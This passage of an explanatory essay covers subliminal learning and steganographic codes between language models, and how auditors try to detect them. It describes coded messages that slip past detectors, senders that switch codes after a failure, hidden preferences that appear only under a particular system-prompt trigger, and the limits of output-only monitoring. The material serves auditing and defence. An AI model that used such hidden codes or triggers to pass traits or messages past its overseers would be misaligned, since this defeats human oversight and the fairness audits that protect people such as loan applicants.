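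Researchers disagree about how widely this happens. Most experiments use low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which needs less compute because it trains a small add-on instead of the whole model. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect disappears when the whole model is trained. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, also found that the effect was usually absent under full training, and that restricting how much a model can change made it stronger. But Tang and colleagues produced the effect without LoRA in a small model, and *Subliminal Steering* (2026) also produced it without LoRA, using a stronger method of giving the teacher its trait. "Artifact" therefore seems too strong a word, but the absence of the effect under one training method is weak evidence that it will be absent under another.

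### Tests that could still notice

An auditor who thought to ask the student about owls would easily find the preference, but a trait that nobody suspects is harder to find.

Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, used a copy of the original model to recover the teacher's instruction from the numbers. They reasoned that the true instruction should make the data more probable than any other instruction. Their program first finds an input, made of numbers instead of words, that makes the model likely to produce the data. It then prompts the model to put that input into words and keeps the sentences that best predict the data.

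In 18 of 20 attempts with Qwen, the recovered instruction named the right animal. One described an assistant with "a profound love for cats". GPT-5.4-mini, which read examples of the data and proposed instructions over many rounds, never named the animal in 20 attempts. The program sometimes recovered the trait even from data that had failed to change a student. It was much less reliable when the researchers had created the teacher's preference by steering its activations, perhaps because no short instruction describes such a change well.

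In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) examined the students instead of the data. They compared each student's weights before and after training and translated the difference into words. This identified nearly every student's trait, including traits that didn't show up in the images they used as another test.

The topic alone may not reveal the attitude, though. Students whose teacher hated cats named a cat as an animal they loved in 39% of answers, almost as often as students whose teacher loved cats (42%), and far more often than the original model (8%). An auditor who found "Welsh" in a loan model's weight changes would still have to test whether the model favoured Welsh applicants or penalised them. Most of these experiments concern favourite animals and similar preferences, so it is uncertain how well a bias about job applicants would pass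 between models.

### When most alarms are false

Even a good detector struggles if coded texts are rare. Suppose one text in 1,000 is coded, and a detector catches 99% of coded texts and wrongly flags 1% of ordinary ones. Among 100,000 texts:

- 100 are coded, and the detector flags 99 of them.
- 99,900 are ordinary, and the detector flags 999 of them.

Only 99 of the 1,098 flagged texts, about 9%, are coded. If a second detector of the same quality made independent mistakes, about 91% of the texts that both flagged would be coded. In practice, the two detectors would probably make many of the same mistakes.

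Real detectors can be much worse than this. Dimgba and Williams (2026), in *StegoGuard-LM*, hid messages in 104 ordinary model responses in two ways, one based on how highly the model ranked each token it chose and the other on choices between synonyms. They then tested a defence that rewrites suspicious text. The table shows the results out of 104:

| What the defence rewrites | Ordinary texts rewritten | Token-rank messages destroyed | Synonym messages destroyed |
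|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 104 | 104 | 103 |
| Texts flagged at a sensitive setting | 35 | 104 | 72 |
| Texts flagged at a strict setting | 1 | 51 | 1 |

Rewriting worked well against both codes, but at the strict setting the detector almost never flagged synonym-coded messages for rewriting. It flagged one such message and one ordinary text, so a flag would not have been evidence of a synonym code. For the token-rank code, if one text in 1,000 were coded, about 5% of flags would be correct.

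The synonym messages were only one to four bits long, but one bit is enough to convey to a loan model whether an applicant is Welsh or English.

A detector that looked only at the text could do no better than chance against a code that perfectly preserved the model's ordinary probabilities. Dimgba and Williams did not test codes of this kind. Rewriting every output would avoid the detection problem, but it can miss codes carried by content and can damage facts, as it did with the loan summaries.

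They also tested a sender that switched codes after a failure. It delivered its message in 12 of 48 cases, compared with 6 for a sender that never switched. After they corrected for 27 comparisons, even this difference of 12.5 percentage points was not statistically significant.

### How many pairs does a small effect need?

An auditor who swaps nationalities and compares decisions doesn't need to detect the code, but does need enough pairs. For an 80% chance of finding a real difference at the usual 5% threshold, the number is roughly

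pairs = 7.85 × *s* / *d*²

where *s* is the share of pairs in which the two versions get different decisions, and *d* is the difference in approval rates. The 7.85 comes from the chosen threshold and the 80% target. For a difference of one percentage point, *d* is 0.01:

| Pairs with different decisions | Pairs needed |
|---|---|
| 2% | About 1,600 |
| 5% | About 3,900 |
| 10% | About 7,800 |

The noise in *s* matters a great deal, but pairing still makes the required sample much smaller. If the auditor instead compared different people from two equally qualified groups, with approval rates near 50%, the same test would need about 39,000 people in each group.

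Halving the difference in approval rates quadruples the number of pairs needed to detect it. Suppose a code causes the denial of one applicant in 1,000, each of whom would otherwise have been approved. The overall gap is then 0.1 percentage points. If 5% of pairs get different decisions, the auditor would need about 390,000 pairs to detect that gap.

### Rare, triggered and delayed signals

Testing only the applications on which the code operates would be far more efficient, but the auditor may not know which they are. If a trigger occurs in one application in 10,000, a random sample of 1,000 has a 90% chance of missing it. The auditor would need to sample about 30,000 applications for a 95% chance of including one with the trigger, and a single odd decision would prove little.

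Nief and colleagues found a trigger of this kind that they had not planted. They trained a student model on numbers from a teacher model that favored wolves, with a standing instruction that identified the student as ChatGPT. With that instruction, the student mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers about preferences, compared with 0.9% when the instruction identified it as Qwen. An auditor who tested only the Qwen version would probably have missed the preference, however many questions they asked. The best precaution is to test a model with the exact instructions its users give it, and then vary them.

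Delay is a different problem, because the steganographic gap misses any effect that comes after the test. Subliminal learning is an extreme case, since the numbers may have no effect until somebody trains a model on them, perhaps months later and at another company. By then, the people who notice the student's odd behaviour may not know which model wrote its training data.

Good records make delayed effects easier to trace. For example, a bank's model might write a note about a customer that another model reads a year later when making a decision. An auditor who has both the note and the decision can rewrite the note and run the decision again, but only if the bank has kept a working copy of the second model.

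No examination of outputs can find a perfectly secure code before the receiver acts on it. If the code also depends on a trigger that the auditor can't guess, testing the receiver may not reveal it either. The auditor would then have to look for evidence in the training data or the model's internals.
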